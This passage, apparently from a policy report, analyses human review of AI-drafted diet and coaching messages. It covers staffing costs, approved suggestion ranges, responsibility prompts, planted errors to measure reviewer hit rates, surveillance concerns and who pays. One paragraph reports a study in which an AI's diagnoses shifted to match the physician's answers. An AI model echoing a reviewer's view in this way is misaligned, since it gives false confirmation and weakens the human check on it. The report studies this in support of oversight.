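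Four minutes per message may be too short for difficult cases. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that speed the service would need 19 posts instead of 17. The extra time can be worthwhile, since human review of notes made by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But clinicians correcting a note often know what it should contain, an advantage that someone reviewing a stranger's coaching record lacks.

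Studies of patient messages give little evidence that having AI write drafts frees up staff hours for review. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with AI drafts spent longer reading, saved no time on replying and sent longer messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a hospital study, clinicians used the draft as a starting point for 58% of messages. Those who kept a good part of the draft wrote faster, but extra reading time cancelled the gain. A service should want reviewers to do this extra reading, but it must allow time for it in their workload.

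### The cost of approval before delivery

The 17 posts do not cover approval of messages to high-risk members. If the service sends each member three messages a day, it has 20,000 members. Suppose 3% of them belong to the four high-risk groups and so receive 1,800 messages a day. Dietitians who spent four minutes approving each message would need 120 hours a day, or 20 posts, so these members would need more staff than all the others.

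Approving a range of safe suggestions for each member takes much less staff time. If a dietitian spends 20 minutes a month on each of the 600 members, deciding which foods, portions and activities the tool may suggest, the work takes about seven hours a day. If one message in 20 then falls outside the approved range and needs four minutes, that adds six hours. The total is about two posts, compared with 20 for approving every message. In a diabetes service where 15% of members took insulin or belonged to another of the groups, approving every message would take 100 posts and approving ranges about 11.

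Approved ranges also reduce delay, which is a serious objection to requiring approval before advice is delivered. A member standing in a shop will not wait until tomorrow to hear which soup to buy, and may ask a general chatbot instead. If the soup is in the approved range, the tool can answer at once. Otherwise, it can suggest something that is and tell the member when to expect a reply. Some questions should not wait in any queue. For example, a person on insulin who feels shaky needs emergency instructions immediately, and then contact with a professional.

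Ranges go out of date. A dietitian may approve bananas for someone whose kidneys then get worse, so a new diagnosis, medicine or blood result should suspend the range until she has reviewed it.

### Telling reviewers that they are responsible

An employer may try to make reviewers more careful by telling them they are responsible for the outcome. Liu and Wu (2026) tested several ways of doing this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform, excluded nine who failed attention checks and analysed the results of the other 96, in four groups of 24.

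Each physician diagnosed ten written cases from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. They gave their own diagnosis first, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and its reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change their answer. The groups differed in what the screen displayed about responsibility.

| Group | Message about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
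|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | The physician alone is responsible | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | The physician and the AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Dynamic responsibility | A prompt to verify the case and take responsibility when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

The dynamic group did 12.5 percentage points better than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), and its members' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Telling physicians that they alone were responsible made no measurable difference, which is a warning to services that rely on a signed statement of accountability. The equal group was less accurate than the control group, though this could be due to chance, and its members' confidence was clearly a worse guide to whether they were right.

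The prompt may not account for all of the improvement. According to the trial's protocol, registered under the same title, the dynamic group also saw how confident the AI was. The protocol mentions no such display for the other groups, and the published article describes the prompt about responsibility as the only difference. If the protocol is right, the extra information could have helped the physicians in the dynamic group as much as the prompt did.

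The trial also does not establish that the prompt reduces automation bias. All four groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's answer. Physicians in the dynamic group then changed their diagnoses more often than those in the control group, so part of the gain probably came from accepting good advice. Liu and Wu do not give separate results for cases where the AI was wrong. They filed their plan before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. They also warn that people may stop noticing the prompts over time.

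The larger problem for a dietitian who reviews finished drafts is that the prompt appears only when the reviewer and the AI disagree. In the trial, a physician who made the same mistake as the AI went straight on to the next case. If a dietitian has not written her own plan, the software has nothing to compare with the draft. A service could instead trigger the prompt when a draft conflicts with the patient's record, such as when it includes potassium chloride for a patient with a kidney diagnosis. That seems promising, but Liu and Wu tested a different intervention.

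Making staff legally or financially liable might have more effect than a message on a screen. Xiao (2026) uses a mathematical model of an online medical service that chooses how much liability its physicians bear and how many to employ. Physicians in the model switch from AI-assisted to independent diagnosis when their share of the liability passes a certain point. That point is lower when a mistake would cause a greater loss, and higher when independent diagnosis takes more effort. The service serves its own interests best by keeping the physicians' share below that point. The model contains no evidence about how real physicians behave, but it gives a reason to doubt that a company will choose the level of liability that makes its reviewers most independent.

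### Measuring hit rates in place of approvals

Although many services could easily count the messages each reviewer approves, the count is useless as a measure of safety because someone who approves everything without reading it will score highest. A better measure is the hit rate, the share of wrong messages that the reviewer catches. To calculate it, the service has to know which messages were wrong, which it can do by planting errors itself.

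At four minutes a message, each reviewer in the triage arrangement reads about 90 messages a day. If the safety lead plants one error a day in each reviewer's queue, the team of 17 will see about 100 in six days, enough to estimate a team hit rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. An individual would see only about 20 in a month, and someone whose true rate was 60% could easily score 40% or 80%. Managers should therefore be slow to judge a person by one month's result. The safety lead also needs to include messages already known to be sound to measure false alarms. The software must stop every planted error from reaching a member, even if the reviewer approves it.

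Basic statistics strongly support planting errors as a way to measure how often reviewers catch the kinds of error that the safety lead plants. The support for planting errors to make reviewers more alert is much weaker, since planting extra cancers among breast images did not improve detection.

Planted errors can also show why a reviewer misses things. *Counting the Bandages* describes an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs, some with one wrong figure, by looking up lines in the companies' published accounts. It caught a third of the errors when allowed one look-up and all of them when allowed nine. It recognised every error it checked, so it missed the others because it had not looked them up. This does not establish how people behave, but a service could run the same comparison with dietitians. If they caught far more errors when they had time to open the record, the service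 should give them more time rather than more training in nutrition.

### Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first

The meal experiment and the Columbia study both suggest that people defer less to wrong advice when they form their own opinion first. A service could ask a dietitian for her main recommendations before showing her the tool's plan. The evidence for this is moderate, and a recent trial gives reason to limit it to selected cases.

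Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians a customised version of GPT-4 to help with written cases. Some saw the AI's analysis first, and others answered first. The system then compared the physician's analysis with its own and commented on where they differed. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using ordinary references. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

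This is more consistent with the earlier evidence than it seems. The AI did at least as well alone as the physicians did with its help, so those who deferred to it usually gained. Because the AI's advice was so good, the experiment is a weak test of whether the method protects against bad advice. It does suggest that asking for an opinion first on every message could lower the average quality of decisions. A service should therefore reserve the method for cases where a rare error would be serious, such as a new plan for a kidney patient, rather than use it for messages like a reminder to stretch.

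Everett and colleagues also found, in a sample of 58 cases, that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The physician's answers had apparently influenced the AI. A dietitian who wrongly thought the salt substitute was safe might likewise get agreement from the tool and mistake it for an independent opinion. To avoid this, the software should complete its analysis before it receives hers.

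### Caseload, rotation and unaided practice

Limits on caseload have good theoretical support, but the experiments do not establish a safe number of messages per day. A service can find its own limit by comparing the share of faulty messages its team catches at 60, 90 and 120 messages a day. If that share falls sharply above 90, the extra approvals provide little protection.

Rotation has only indirect support, from the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites. Still, moving between review and conversations with members every hour or so would be easy to arrange. It would also give dietitians regular practice in asking what people eat and what they put on it, the skill they seem most likely to lose.

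Unaided practice would serve the same purpose more directly. Each reviewer could write one plan a week from the patient's record without the tool, then compare it with the tool's version. For a staff of 28, an hour each would take 4% of weekly review time. This would be a precaution, because the colonoscopy studies left the risk of skill loss uncertain and did not test whether practice prevents it.

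### Testing staff without spying on them

Reviewers may see planted errors as a trap and detailed records of their work as surveillance, and they have some reason to. Software that logs which parts of a patient's record a dietitian opened can also log when she paused, and a manager under pressure to cut costs may use the data to demand faster work. Staff who fear punishment for missed errors may also flag far too much, which would fill the queue and make good advice worse.

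A service can answer much of this objection by telling staff in advance that it plants errors, what it records and who can see the results. Managers could see only the team's hit rate and how it changes with caseload and time of day. Those figures reflect the managers' decisions as much as the reviewers' work. Each reviewer could see their own results and use them for training.

The results can't be completely anonymous, because the service must be able to act if one dietitian repeatedly approves dangerous plans. It can set a rule beforehand, for example that the safety lead will look at an individual's results only after that person misses a set number of the most serious errors. Recording keystrokes or pauses adds little to what planted errors already measure, so a service has no good safety reason to do it.

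### Who pays for review

Review takes about 1.8 hours per member per year under the triage arrangement, and 9.1 hours if reviewers read everything. If a reviewer's time costs the employer $50 an hour, triage costs $91 per member per year and full reading costs $456, before the cost of approvals for high-risk members. A company that sells subscriptions could add the $91 to its price, but competitors without reviewers would be cheaper, and customers cannot easily see the difference in safety.

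Public insurance could pay instead, but Medicare's fees for its diabetes prevention course include no separate payment for checking advice, so a provider earns nothing extra for employing a safety reviewer. CMS's *Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program Expanded Model* (2026) lists a payment of $27 per person for a live group session and $18 for an online session that people take in their own time. With a maximum of 22 sessions, this makes $594 or $396 a year. The provider also gets $153 when someone loses 5% of their weight, and smaller sums for further loss and for keeping the weight off. At the assumed wage, reading every message would cost more than all the attendance payments for the online course.

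The US health department asked how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. In a joint letter on 23 February, the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics and the American Society for Nutrition (2026) argued that insurance mostly pays for separate services and human labour, and therefore neglects AI tools that support care over a long period. They add that payment pilots have favoured imaging, diagnosis and acute care over prevention and nutrition. They want Medicare and other public programmes to treat AI as part of the infrastructure of good care, and to include tools that identify and monitor people at nutritional risk.

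The letter requests federal money to monitor tools after their introduction and to educate clinicians, but not to pay dietitians for the time they spend reviewing AI output. It also criticizes the lack of a common federal framework for liability, audits and how far clinicians may rely on such software. If the government paid for the tools but not for dietitians' review time, clinics would have a stronger incentive to adopt AI but no new means of checking it.

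Review time could be part of what the two bodies call infrastructure. An insurer might pay a fixed sum per member for oversight if the service reports the share of planted errors its reviewers catch and the share of high-risk members with an up-to-date approved range. A fee for each approved message would be worse, because it would reward speed. The fixed sum would pay for the work that protects members, though no trial has tested this proposal.

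### Replacing or reassigning coaches and dietitians

An employer that introduces an AI coach can dismiss its human coaches or give them different work. In the example, moving from full review to triage removes about 66 posts, so staff have good reason to ask which their employer intends, particularly after NEDA closed its helpline.

A company that offers the diabetes prevention course cannot simply remove the coaches and bill Medicare for the app. Each claim for a session must identify a coach, even when people take the course online in their own time. The CDC, the American public health agency that sets the standards for the course, also describes a trained lifestyle coach as a feature of the course. But the coach may be a volunteer, and the rules do not require anyone with clinical knowledge to check the advice.

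Medicare began paying for the online version in January 2026, in a test that runs through 2029. CMS will evaluate whether people do as well online as in live classes. If average results are similar, employers could argue for fewer live coaches, though rare harm may not show up in averages.

Reassigning coaches to review work would preserve some jobs and keep people who know the members. Coaches are well suited to reviewing messages about motivation, routine exercise and complaints. If a third of the 17 review posts required clinical knowledge, the service would need about six dietitians and could fill the other 11 posts with trained coaches. Some coaches may dislike the change, because they chose the job to talk to people and would now spend the day reading. Rotation would also help with this.

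The order of the changes affects safety as well as staff. A service that dismisses its coaches before measuring its triage software may find that it needs them back. It could instead run the software alongside the existing staff for several months, plant errors in both streams and cut posts only if the smaller team catches at least as much serious harm. This would cost money, but the service would learn how many reviewers it needs while it still employs them.
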